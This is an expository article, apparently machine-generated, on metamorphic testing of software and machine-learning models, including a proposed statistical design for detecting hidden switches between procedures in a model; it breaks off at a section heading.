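# Metamorphic relations as a tool for detecting hidden regime changes in models

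## Testing a program when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing is a way to find errors in software when the correct output is unknown. The tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they would be if the program were correct. The method dates from 1998. Researchers first tried it on conventional programs such as search routines and equation solvers, and now also use it on machine-learning models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Because the check compares a program's behaviour on different inputs, it might also help find where a model silently changes how it arrives at its answers.

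### The oracle problem

Testing a program normally means running it on a chosen input and comparing the output with the correct one. An oracle is whatever allows the tester to make that comparison, such as a table of known values or a person with a calculator. Many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, which testers call the oracle problem. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester could check the answer by generating every possible path and comparing their lengths, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points. The same problem can arise in much smaller tasks. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, ask whether −0.5365 is the right output for sin(12), which a tester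 can't determine without a second, trusted way of computing sines.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the founding report on the method, started from a different complaint, that testers paid attention to tests that revealed an error but usually did nothing more with tests that passed. It proposed building new tests from the passed ones, on the assumption that the program still contained an error even though its output looked correct.

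One of its examples is a program that solves linear equations by elimination. Swapping two of the equations cannot change the solution. The program had a deliberate fault in the step that chooses the pivot, the coefficient used to eliminate a variable from the other equations. On one set of three equations, the faulty program still gave the correct solution, so a tester who substituted it back into the equations would have found nothing wrong. After two of the equations were swapped, the program reported that no solution existed. The two outputs contradict each other, so a tester can detect the fault without knowing the correct solution.

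Segura and colleagues point out that work on numerical programs had already checked identities between outputs before the report, and that metamorphic testing extended this idea to relations of any type.

### Metamorphic relations

Let f be the function that a program ought to compute. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, follow the traditional definition and write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

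Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here Rᵢ is a relation between inputs and Rₒ is a relation between outputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. This implication must be a necessary property of f and involve at least two inputs. A tester can use the fact that a sine always lies between −1 and 1, but this is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns only one output at a time.

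For the sine of an angle in degrees, one such relation is sin(x) = sin(180 − x). The input relation is x₂ = 180 − x₁ and the output relation is equality. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) works through it with x₁ = 57.3. Suppose the program returns 0.8415 for this input, and the tester then runs it on 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 and gets 0.8402. The outputs differ by 0.0013, so the program has failed on at least one of the two inputs. The tester cannot tell which from the relation alone, but 0.8415 is in fact correct to four places, so the error is in the second run. The original test input, 57.3, is called the source input, and 122.7, which the tester constructs from it, is called the follow-up input.

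Sometimes the tester needs the first output to construct the follow-up input. If the shortest path from a to b passes through c, then the lengths of the shortest paths from a to c and from c to b must add up to the length of the whole path, but the tester learns of a suitable c only from the first run. This relation can't be split into one relation between inputs and another between outputs. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues therefore uses a wider definition, in which a metamorphic relation is any necessary relation over a sequence of inputs and their outputs. The narrower definition, in which a relation between inputs implies a relation between outputs, is enough for nearly all the relations that testers apply to language models.

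A violation, meaning a pair of outputs that breaks a valid relation, proves that a conventional program is faulty. Satisfying a relation doesn't prove a program correct, since a program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy sin(x) = sin(180 − x). Chen and colleagues tested a faulty sine program that was correct on all five angles whose sines people usually know by heart (0, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees). From each angle, they built follow-up inputs using ten relations. One relation failed for all five angles, two never failed, and sin(x) = sin(180 − x) failed for two angles. A tester who used only one relation might therefore have seen violations at all five angles or at none, depending on the relation.

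### Relations for language models

Language models make the oracle problem worse. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) that a summary or an answer to a question can take many acceptable forms, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Checking each output by hand is slow, and it is often easier to say how two outputs should compare.

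In an invariance relation, the output should stay the same when the input is changed. The name comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapted metamorphic tests to language models. In one of its examples, the model judges the sentiment of a text before and after a place name is changed. Cho and colleagues found a violation of an invariance relation in GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4 first answered "neutral" (neither), but after the input was paraphrased it answered "entailment" (the sentence follows). "Neutral" was correct, since the man in the text might have been playing at home and not performing, but the test exposed the fault without using that knowledge.

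A directional relation states how the output should change when the input changes. For example, adding a word to a search query should never increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues searched Google for "metamorphic", they got about 4.2 million results, while "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, which satisfies the relation. The catalogue compiled by Cho and colleagues includes the relation that adding positive text to a review should make a language model's sentiment rating more positive. Adding "The staff were very kind" to a hotel review, for instance, should not lower its rating.

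With language, it is easy to write a relation that is not quite true. Zheng and colleagues use "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as an example of invariance, which works if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. On a five-star scale, "excellent" should score higher than "good", and a tester who required equal scores would raise a false alarm, a reported violation that is not a fault. The same problem occurs in ordinary software. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) deals with deciding whether a violation comes from a fault in the program or from a relation that does not fully fit the case.

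### Procedures and regimes

A metamorphic relation concerns only inputs and outputs. The procedure is the computation by which a program or model gets from one to the other, and one program can contain several procedures. Chen and colleagues print a short program named Power that raises a number u to the power v in three ways. If v is 0, it returns 1. If v is a positive whole number, it multiplies v copies of u together. For any other v, it computes e^(v ln u), summing a series to get the logarithm. Given 1.5 and 3, Power multiplies and returns 3.375. Given 1.5 and 3.5, it uses the logarithm and returns about 4.134. Someone who sees only these two results can't tell that Power computed them differently.

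A regime is a range of inputs, or a period of time, over which a model uses one procedure. Power has three regimes, and a reader can find the borders between them in its code. A learned model's borders can't be found this way, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights. A hidden regime change is a switch from one procedure to another that is not marked in the output.

Suppose a model looks up the sum in a table when both numbers are below 100, and otherwise adds column by column and carries. The table needs 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Covering all numbers below a million would take a trillion entries, so the model can't look up every sum. It would get 38 + 47 = 85 from the table and 4,738 + 2,615 = 7,353 by calculation, but the two answers look alike.

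Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. The usual view is that adults retrieve a sum like 3 + 2 from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the rival view that adults may count, very fast and without awareness of it, when both numbers are 4 or less. Adults would give the right answer under either view, so the two sides argue from response times. For sums of the form n + 1, the response times they cite rise by 28 milliseconds per step among the smallest problems and by 7 milliseconds among somewhat larger ones. Thevenot and Barrouillet take this as evidence of a border at 4, but their opponents see no border there in the same data.

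When a language model can run code, an outsider can sometimes watch both procedures. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a code tool and had it add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits. The model usually computed the sum with a short Python script, but it occasionally failed to use the tool, and this accounted for some of its errors. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the tool. This establishes that two procedures produce the same kind of answer, but not whether each has its own range of inputs.

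*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) gives the published definition closest to a hidden regime change. It defines an "algorithmic phase transition" as a switch between substantially different internal mechanisms on closely related tasks, such as adding four-digit and eight-digit numbers.

### Two other kinds of change

A model can also become outdated because the world has changed. The technical term is concept drift, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines it through the joint probability of inputs X and correct labels Y. Drift has occurred between time t and a later time t + w if

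Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pₜ₊ᵥᵥ(X, Y)

A spam filter suffers from concept drift when spammers take up new phrases. What the filter has learned is now obsolete, a problem that *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (2024) describes in general terms, but the filter itself works as before and will classify a message from last year the same way it did then. A hidden regime change is a change in how the model itself works, and it can happen when nothing outside the model has changed. For instance, if a company replaces the model behind an online service without announcing it, last year's message may well be classified differently.

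Sudden changes during training are different, although they are described in similar terms. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports an abrupt change in a small language model around steps 230 to 250 of all five training runs, when short fragments of text began to fuse into complete words. Training alters the weights, so this is a difference between an earlier and a later version of the model. The adding model above switches while its weights stay fixed, every time the numbers grow from two digits to three, and it switches back when they shrink.

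### From a broken relation to a change of procedure

Hidden regime changes matter to anyone who relies on tests, because results from one regime may not hold in another. Suppose the adding model's stored answers for short sums are always right, but the column-by-column procedure it uses for long sums fails 40% of the time. If 95% of the sums in a test set are short, the measured error rate will be 2%. A user who adds only long numbers will see errors twenty times as often.

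Real models show failures of roughly this kind. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a small language model trained on arithmetic lost its accuracy on numbers with more digits, even where training had improved its internal representation of numbers. The paper concludes that such training need not produce a rule-like procedure for addition beyond the range of the training examples. The loss of accuracy does not by itself show that the model switched procedures, because a single procedure that works badly on long numbers would have the same effect.

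Metamorphic relations look promising here because the tester can put the source input on one side of a suspected border and the follow-up input on the other. For example, raising one of two numbers by 1 must raise their sum by 1. With 99 + 5 as the source and 100 + 5 as the follow-up, the hypothetical model recalls the first sum, 104, and calculates the second. If the second output is 115, the relation fails because the model changed procedure between the two runs. But a model with only one procedure and a fault in its handling of zeros could give the same two outputs. And if both procedures add correctly, the relation holds even though the model switches.

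A tester who only wants to find errors can count any violation of a valid relation as a fault and look for the cause during repair. But Zheng and colleagues already list understanding language models, as well as verifying them, among the uses of metamorphic testing, and understanding a model requires knowing the cause. When does a broken relation show that the model changed its procedure, and when does it show only that a single procedure gave a wrong answer?

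## What a broken relation can show about a change of procedure

A tester can record which lines of an ordinary program run on each input, and so see whether the program handled two inputs the same way. Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025) give the example of a short program that should return the absolute difference between two numbers, x and y. If x is greater than y, it returns x − y, which is correct. Otherwise it returns y − x + 1, which is 1 too high.

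For 2 and 3, the program takes the second branch and returns 2, but the right answer is 1. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can swap the numbers, which should not change their difference. For 3 and 2, the program takes the first branch and returns 1, so the relation fails and the tester has found the bug. Adding 1 to both numbers should not change their difference either, but 3 and 4 go through the same branch as 2 and 3, so the program returns 2 again and the relation holds even though both answers are wrong.

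Swapping the two numbers works because it usually makes the program take the other branch. It misses the bug when the numbers are equal, because the source and follow-up inputs are then identical and the program returns 1 both times instead of 0.

### Comparing the paths of two runs

Testers often judge a set of tests by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run in at least one test. Line coverage can't tell the two relations apart. If the source inputs are (2, 3) and (6, 2), then both relations run every line of the program, but only swapping reveals the bug. Ba and colleagues therefore propose metamorphic coverage, which counts the lines that run on one input of a pair and not on the other. If Cov(t) is the set of lines that run on input t, then

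MC(tₐ, t_b) = (Cov(tₐ) ∪ Cov(t_b)) − (Cov(tₐ) ∩ Cov(t_b))

This set contains two lines for the swapped pair, the one that returns x − y and the one that returns y − x + 1. It is empty for the pair made by adding 1.

Ba and colleagues checked metamorphic coverage against 64 bugs that metamorphic tests had already found and developers had fixed. The bugs were in two database systems (SQLite and DuckDB), a compiler for machine-learning models, and two programs that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied. For 50 of the bugs, the coverage included at least one line of the fix. One of these bugs involved an SQLite table with a single empty value. Two queries that should have counted the same rows returned 0 and 1, because only the first went through a step in which SQLite wrongly treated the value as one that could not be empty.

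The other 14 bugs were all in the database systems. For each bug, the faulty function ran for both queries, but the program called it from different places, and only one of the calls triggered the fault. Two inputs can therefore run the same faulty lines and still be treated differently, because the lines receive different data.

In random sets of the SQLite bugs drawn by Ba and colleagues, the number of bugs also correlated more strongly with metamorphic coverage (0.94) than with line coverage (0.71). When they used metamorphic coverage to guide the generation of new database tests, the tests found an average of 6.2 bugs in 24 hours, compared with 4.4 for ordinary code coverage and 6.5 for a method designed specifically for databases.

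The paper acknowledges two limits of metamorphic coverage. First, a relation can fail even when coverage is zero. In the paper's example, a one-line program adds 1,000 to its input. A larger input should give a larger output, but if the input is close to the largest number the computer can store, the sum overflows and typically comes out negative. Coverage is zero because both runs execute the same line. Second, coverage can be high even when a test is useless. If the source input runs all of the code and the follow-up input triggers none of the program's logic, coverage is 100%, but there is no second result worth comparing.

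Inferring a difference in path from a failed relation has a further limit. Failed relations revealed all 64 bugs, so the figure of 50 does not cover pairs for which the relation held. In randomly generated tests, metamorphic coverage was above zero for every testing method and every program. Pairs for which the relation holds normally differ somewhat in path, and the difference is not a sign of a fault.

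### Do bigger differences reveal more faults?

The idea behind metamorphic coverage already appears in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, where Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on 21 faulty versions of a program that finds the shortest path between two points. Swapping the start and the end revealed the most failures, and renumbering the points of the network revealed fewer. After a swap, the program searches from the opposite end, whereas after renumbering it does much the same search with different labels. They concluded that the best relations are those that make the second run differ most from the first, but they did not define "different".

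Cao, Zhou and Chen (2013), in *On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities*, made this measurable. They collected 86 programs in seven packages, ranging from a 95-line shortest-path program to versions of bash, a command interpreter of about 60,000 lines. Some faults were planted, and others were real mistakes in students' assignments. Each package had 10 to 43 relations.

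For every program and relation, Cao and colleagues measured the violation rate and the average distance between the source run and the follow-up run. Their simplest distance is the number of branches that only one of the two runs takes, where a branch is one of the two outcomes of a decision in the code. They also counted statements instead of branches, and for each they tried two measures that account for how often it ran, which made six distances in all. For each program, they then calculated the correlation between distance and violation rate across the relations. They excluded two student programs that never violated any relation and may have been correct, and one version of bash that crashed too often to measure, which left 83 programs.

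The branch distance had an average correlation of 0.75 with the violation rate, ranging from 0.54 for the search tool grep to 0.95 for the text editor sed. For the corresponding statement distance, the average correlation was only 0.28. It was −0.71 for a set of calculators for very large whole numbers, so relations with more distant runs tended to reveal fewer failures there. The result therefore depends heavily on how one measures the difference between two runs.

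Cao and colleagues explain why similar runs tend to hide faults. A relation can hold in a faulty program because neither run reached the fault, because one run reached it but gave the right answer by chance, or because both reached it and their wrong answers agreed. Similar runs are more likely to both miss the fault or to give matching wrong answers. The absolute-difference program gave matching wrong answers when the tester added 1 to both numbers.

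Both studies support using crossing pairs in tests, but they start from a known difference in path and infer the chance of a failure. A tester looking for a hidden regime change has to start from a failure and infer a difference in path that can't be observed.

### From branches to regimes

Let r(x) be the regime that an input x falls in, and let gᵣ be the procedure that a model uses in regime r. The model's output is then

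f(x) = gᵣ₍ₓ₎(x)

The absolute-difference program fits this description. In regime 1, where x is greater than y, the procedure is x − y, and in regime 2 it is y − x + 1. Anyone with the code can see both r and g, but an outsider studying a language model sees only f.

The results on branches apply to models only by analogy. A neural network puts every input through largely the same sequence of multiplications and additions, with no separate lines of code for different kinds of question, so counting the operations that ran on one input but not the other would reveal very little. It is also less clear what counts as a different procedure. People adding two long numbers carry in some columns and not in others, but most people would call this one procedure with an optional step. Sun and colleagues' definition of an algorithmic phase transition requires "substantially different" mechanisms, which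 leaves some room for judgement.

If we accept the analogy, there are four possible cases. The table shows them for the hypothetical adding model, which recalls sums of two numbers below 100 and calculates the rest. The relation is that raising one number by 1 should raise the sum by 1.

| | Both inputs in the same regime | Inputs in different regimes |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation holds** | 38 + 47 gives 85 and 39 + 47 gives 86, both from memory | 99 + 5 gives 104 from memory and 100 + 5 gives 105 by calculation |
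| **Relation fails** | 4,234 + 2,615 gives 6,849 and 4,235 + 2,615 gives 6,840, both by calculation, with a lost carry in the second | 99 + 5 gives 104 from memory and 100 + 5 gives 115 by a faulty calculation |

The tester can see which row a pair belongs to but wants to know the column, and a failure in the bottom left looks the same as one in the bottom right. The program that adds 1,000 belongs in the bottom left because its single line is enough to break the relation.

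The top-right case is harder still. If both procedures are correct, then f(x) is the right answer whatever r(x) is. The border could be at 100, at 1,000 or nowhere, and every output would be the same. Neither a relation nor an oracle can reveal the switch, because every output is correct. They also can't reveal a switch between two faulty procedures that make identical mistakes on the inputs the tester tries.

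A metamorphic relation can hold even when a program switches procedures. The program Power, for example, multiplies for positive whole exponents and uses logarithms for fractional ones. Since u³ × u^0.5 = u^3.5, a tester can compare its outputs for these three exponents. For u = 1.5, Power gets 3.375 by multiplying, and 1.2247 and 4.1335 by logarithms. The product of the first two is 4.1335, so the relation holds. At most, the results might differ in the last few decimal places, and testers normally ignore such differences as rounding errors. To detect this kind of switch, a tester needs evidence other than the outputs, such as response times.

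A failed relation also can't prove by itself that a model changed procedure. Any pattern of outputs could come from a single procedure, because one can always describe the whole model as one procedure with an "if" in it. A failure is therefore evidence of a change only relative to particular alternatives. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the failure would be if the model had switched procedures than if it had used one of the single procedures a tester considers plausible.

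### How crossing pairs disappear in an average

A tester who ignores regimes will usually report one violation rate for all pairs. Suppose that a relation fails for 18% of pairs within a regime and for 60% of crossing pairs, and that 5% of the tester's pairs cross a border. The first figure is similar to what testers have measured on language models, and the other two are invented for illustration. The overall violation rate is

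0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 60% = 20.1%

The failure rate more than triples at the border, but the total rises by only 2.1 percentage points. To notice this, the tester could compare the mixed pairs with a control group of pairs that all lie within one regime. If the two groups have violation rates p₁ and p₂, with an average of p, the number of pairs needed in each group is about

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

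The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give the test a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. With rates of 18% and 20.1%, each group needs about 5,500 pairs. If half of the pairs in the test group cross the border, its violation rate is 39% and about 70 pairs per group are enough. If all of them cross, each group needs about 20.

Inspecting the failures one by one is not much better. Crossing pairs account for 3 of the 20.1 percentage points, or about 15% of the failures. A tester who took a random failure as evidence of a switch would be wrong about 85% of the time.

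Pairs that all cross the border are therefore far more useful than a large random sample, but the tester has to know roughly where the border is to construct them. A general test set is badly suited to finding the border because its pairs fall wherever the source inputs happen to be.

### Random outputs

So far, each input has had one output. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, and this alone can break a relation. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the wording, and a tester runs two wordings once each. The answers will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. This violation rate is as high as the one assumed above for pairs within a regime, even though the wording has no effect. The tester can detect the run-to-run variation by running the same wording twice, since the repeats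 will also disagree 18% of the time.

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer addressed this problem in 2007 with statistical metamorphic testing. As Yoo describes it in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, the tester runs the source and follow-up inputs N times each, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the two sets of outputs could have the same mean. The program passes if they could, and probably has a fault if they couldn't.

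Guderlei and Mayer had tried the method on a program that computes a standard function from statistics. Yoo applied it to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The program had to choose which features to put in the next version of a piece of software without exceeding a budget. Listing the features in a different order should not change the average score of the solutions, though individual runs will differ. Yoo planted faults in the program and found that the method detected certain classes of them. Yoo also points out that a program may pass on one problem and fail on another, so testing on a single problem is not enough.

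The statistics come from work on random programs in general. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, compare a program with a trusted version of it by running each one n times. If the averages are x̄ and ȳ and the standard deviations are sₓ and s_y, they conclude that the programs differ when

|x̄ − ȳ| / (s/√n) > t, where s = √(sₓ² + s_y²)

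The threshold t depends on n and on how often the tester is willing to reject a correct program. Guderlei and colleagues report that, in their experience, the approximation behind the test is good enough when n is above 30. The test can reject a correct program or pass a faulty one, and they consider the second error much more serious. Earlier methods controlled the probability of one error and left the other unknown. Guderlei and colleagues calculate both probabilities and reduce them by repeating the test.

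In statistical metamorphic testing, the source and follow-up inputs take the place of the two programs. The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution, so the program can't carry anything over from one run to the next. With a chatbot, the tester would have to start a new conversation for each run, and the test would be invalid if the provider replaced the model partway through.

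Two sets of outputs can have the same average but different distributions. If a model always gives 105 when it recalls a certain sum, but gives 95 half the time and 115 half the time when it calculates the sum, the average is 105 in both cases. Guderlei and colleagues therefore also compare how far the outputs lie from their average, which here is 0 for recall and 10 for calculation. This matters for hidden regime changes because two procedures might be equally accurate on average but differ in how much their answers vary.

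### Relations as guesses about how a system works

In *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues drop the requirement that a relation be a necessary property of the correct program. In what they call metamorphic exploration, a user learns how a system behaves by trying out any relation that seems plausible. If the relation fails, the cause may be a wrong assumption by the user rather than a fault in the system.

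Zhou and colleagues give the example of a student who searches Google for "American inventors" and assumes that the same search in Chinese will bring up a similar list. Instead, Thomas Edison comes first in the Chinese results but is not in the top five in the English ones. Another user might have assumed that the lists would differ because Chinese speakers are interested in different inventors. Zhou and colleagues regard both assumptions as legitimate, although the result counts against the first and in favour of the second.

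A relation can also fail without showing why. Zhou and colleagues mirrored 400 photographs of faces, which should not affect whether a program finds a face in them. MATLAB's face detector gave a different result for 44 of the 400. Knowing this, a user could run the detector on both versions of a picture, but the failures don't show what the detector does differently when it misses a face.

The search example suggests how to look for a hidden regime change. A tester can assume in turn that the model uses each suspected procedure, work out what each assumption predicts, and choose a relation for which the predictions conflict.

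### Designing a test for a hidden regime change

The design below combines the methods above with standard statistics. It is a proposal by analogy with software testing, worked out on a hypothetical model. These studies have not tried it on language models.

The tester first lists the procedures the model might be using. Suppose a model is known to lose carries in long sums. It might add every sum column by column without carrying, or it might do so only for longer sums and recall the answers when both numbers are below 100. For addition, the tester could simply check whether the model answers 85 to 38 + 47, but the same reasoning applies to tasks without an oracle.

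The next step is to choose a relation for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. Swapping the two numbers does not help, because under either hypothesis the order would not change the model's answer. Raising one number by 1 is not much better, because the relation fails under both hypotheses. For example, a model that adds by columns without carrying would give 159 for 134 + 25 but 150 for 135 + 25, when the answer should rise by 1.

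Adding 100 to the first number should add 100 to the sum, and this relation distinguishes a model that changes procedure from one that doesn't. If a model recalls short sums but adds longer ones in columns and loses the carry, it gives 85 for 38 + 47 and 175 for 138 + 47. The relation breaks, because the second answer should be 185. If the model uses the same faulty column procedure for both sums, it gives 75 and 175. Both answers are wrong, but they differ by 100, so the relation holds.

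A broken relation can reveal a change of procedure when each procedure satisfies the relation on its own, even if it gives wrong answers. Let T be the change to the input and U the change it should cause in the output, and suppose that g(T(x)) = U(g(x)) for both procedures, g₁ and g₂. A pair of inputs within one regime then never breaks the relation. If x is in regime 1 and T(x) is in regime 2, the relation requires the output U(g₁(x)), and the model gives g₂(T(x)), which equals U(g₂(x)). If U never turns two different outputs into the same one, the relation fails exactly when g₁(x) and g₂(x) differ. A failure is then evidence of a switch and not just of an error, provided that the tester's list of rival procedures is complete.

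The list will rarely be complete, so it is safer to use several relations. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying at least k relations to each source input, all with different forms of expected output. In experiments on seven programs, sets of tests that came closer to this standard usually found more faults. The number need not be large. A 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites a study of six programs in which an average of three to six varied relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. Those figures are for faults in conventional software, and the number needed to distinguish procedures in a model could be different.

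In the example, the tester could then sweep the first number from 8 to 998 in steps of 10 while keeping the second at 47, so that every sum requires a carry. At each step, the tester adds 100 to the first number and checks the relation. If the model recalls short sums, the relation will fail from 8 to 98 and hold from 108 onwards. If the model uses columns throughout, the relation will always hold. If the model has one procedure that becomes less reliable as numbers grow, the violation rate will probably change gradually.

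A sweep is unnecessary for some conventional programs. A technique called semi-proving runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and works out which inputs break a relation. Chen and colleagues' *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* describes its use on a program that should return the median of three numbers, a, b and c, but lacks a necessary path. The technique showed that the relation fails when b < a < c, which gives a programmer far more information than a single failing case such as a = 1.3, b = −2.8 and c = 3.6. A sweep searches for a similar condition by trial and error.

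If the model's answers to the same input vary, the tester repeats both inputs at every step. The disagreement between repeats of the same input shows how many failures to expect from randomness alone. The tester needs to measure this separately at each step because a model may become less consistent as the numbers grow, which would raise the violation rate without any switch in procedure.

The next task is to decide whether the results contain a real break. A change-point test compares a description of the sweep in which the violation rate follows a smooth curve with one in which it jumps at some point τ. The tester calculates how much better the second description fits for every possible τ and keeps the largest improvement. If the first description is a flat line instead of a smooth curve, any gradual decline in reliability will look like a switch. One could also compare the full distributions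 of outputs on either side of each point and look for where they differ most.

Testing many positions makes it easy to find a break by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests at neighbouring positions share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The usual remedy is to simulate many sweeps in which the smooth curve is true, record the largest improvement in each, and report a break only if the real improvement is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

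Finally, the tester confirms the break near 100 on fresh inputs. The tester makes new pairs that cross 100 and an equal number that don't, with the same carries in both groups, and predicts the result before running them. With violation rates of 60% and 18%, a small sample of about 20 pairs per group would be enough. The tester can also check predictions that the sweep didn't test. If the model recalls a sum only when both numbers are below 100, the same break should appear when the first number stays at 47 and the second one rises. Writing 38 as 038 would help to show whether the break depends on the size of a number or on how many digits it has.

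A break that survives these checks rules out the smooth single procedures on the tester's list, but a single procedure can also fail abruptly. The one-line program that adds 1,000, for example, gives correct answers up to a certain input and wrong ones for every larger input. To tell this kind of failure from a switch between procedures, researchers have to look inside the model and compare the circuits it uses on either side of the border.

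## What metamorphic testing of machine learning has found and missed

Researchers began applying metamorphic testing to machine learning around 2008, ten years after Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method. They first tested programs that learn from data, then driving systems and game-playing agents, and more recently language models. Almost all of them were looking for faults, but their results are also relevant to hidden regime changes because they show how often relations fail in practice and how much a failure can reveal.

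### Classifiers with faults in their code

A classifier learns from labelled examples and then predicts the label of a new case. The tester usually has no independent way of knowing the right label, so the oracle problem applies. In *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing*, Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) set out to list changes to the data whose effect on the output a tester can predict. Hasan (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software*, gives their six types: reordering the data, reversing it, adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, adding data and removing data.

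In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) defined 11 relations and tried them on the k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes classifiers in Weka, a popular open-source package. K-nearest neighbours gives a new case the most common label among the k training examples most similar to it. Naive Bayes calculates how probable each label is from the case's separate attributes. Under one relation, the prediction should stay the same when the tester multiplies all values of an attribute by a constant and adds another constant, as when converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

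Weka's naive Bayes program broke this relation, partly because it rounds every number to a multiple of the average gap between neighbouring distinct values in the training data. For the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the gap is 2.67. A new case with the value 3.9 rounds to 2.67, as does the training value 2. If the tester adds 1 to every number, the new case becomes 4.9 and rounds to 5.33, as does the training value that used to be 5. The prediction can therefore change even though the case stands in the same place relative to the others. A sweep would show sharp breaks where the rounded value changes, even though the program uses the same procedure throughout.

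Other violations were harmless. When several labels are equally common among the nearest neighbours, Weka picks the one that comes first in its list, so permuting the labels can change the prediction. Xie and colleagues don't call this a defect, since the program has to choose somehow. They distinguish relations that every correct program must satisfy from relations that a user merely expects to hold. The k-nearest-neighbours program broke only expected relations, while naive Bayes also broke necessary ones.

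Xie and colleagues planted small random faults in both programs and ran 300 random source inputs. The relations exposed 19 of 24 faults in k-nearest neighbours and 20 of 26 in naive Bayes. Seven of the 11 missed faults could not have shown up in these tests. A relation's usefulness could vary between programs. For example, multiplying and adding constants exposed 18 faults in naive Bayes but none in k-nearest neighbours.

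One planted fault is particularly relevant to hidden procedures. To compare two cases, k-nearest neighbours should add up their squared differences over all attributes, but the faulty version overwrote the running total each time, so only the last attribute counted. On data with well-separated classes, it got only 1.55% of labels wrong, compared with 0.06% for the correct program, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a fault. But when Xie and colleagues added an attribute with the same value for every case, which should make no difference, the prediction changed in 27% of tests. Testing a relation can thus distinguish two procedures that are almost equally accurate on ordinary data. However, the researchers knew about the fault in advance, and the faulty program used the same procedure for every input.

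### Driving systems and game-playing policies

Weka's classifiers are handwritten code, but with driving systems researchers began to test trained neural networks, whose errors can't be traced to a line of code. *DeepTest* (2017) altered the weather, lighting or sharpness of a camera image and compared the steering angles that a network produced before and after. A car can safely steer slightly differently on the same stretch of road, so requiring identical angles would cause many false alarms, while a very loose requirement would miss failures. *DeepTest* therefore allowed a squared deviation of at most λ times the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, with λ set by the tester. Any such tolerance also hides a switch between two procedures that produce nearly the same steering angles.

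*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a 2018 system by Zhang and colleagues that used generative networks to show the same scene in different weather. The system produced better images than *DeepTest* but required training the image generator first. In 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied metamorphic testing to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

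Testers can turn driving rules, such as slowing down by 25% in rain, into relations, but many other tasks have no such rules. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) looked for a more general source of relations for action policies, which choose an agent's next action from its current situation. Policies are hard to test because some failures are unavoidable. If a car appears directly in front of the agent, no policy could prevent a crash, so the crash doesn't show that the policy is faulty.

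They solved this by comparing each situation with a slightly harder one. In the driving game Highway, for example, an agent that can get through traffic should also get through the same traffic with one fewer car. If the agent reaches the end of the road with the extra car but crashes without it, the crash was avoidable. In a moon-landing game, they raised or lowered the ground to give the agent less or more time, and in a game about a walking robot, they made the terrain rougher or smoother. Where chance played a part, they ran the agent 50 times in each situation and compared how often it failed.

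Highway was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible behaviour. On average, the trained policy failed more often than necessary in 589 test situations, and the relations identified 553 of them, or 94%. In the moon-landing game, at least half of the failures they examined were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every crash as a fault would have been wrong at least half the time.

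Eniser and colleagues also explain why small changes work best. If the second situation is much harder, the policy will probably fail in both, and if it is much easier, the policy will probably succeed in both. A small change is more likely to put one situation on each side of the border between success and failure. Such a pair resembles a crossing pair, but the border between success and failure need not be a border between procedures. The policy might drive the same way on both sides and run out of room on one of them.

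### CheckList and METAL

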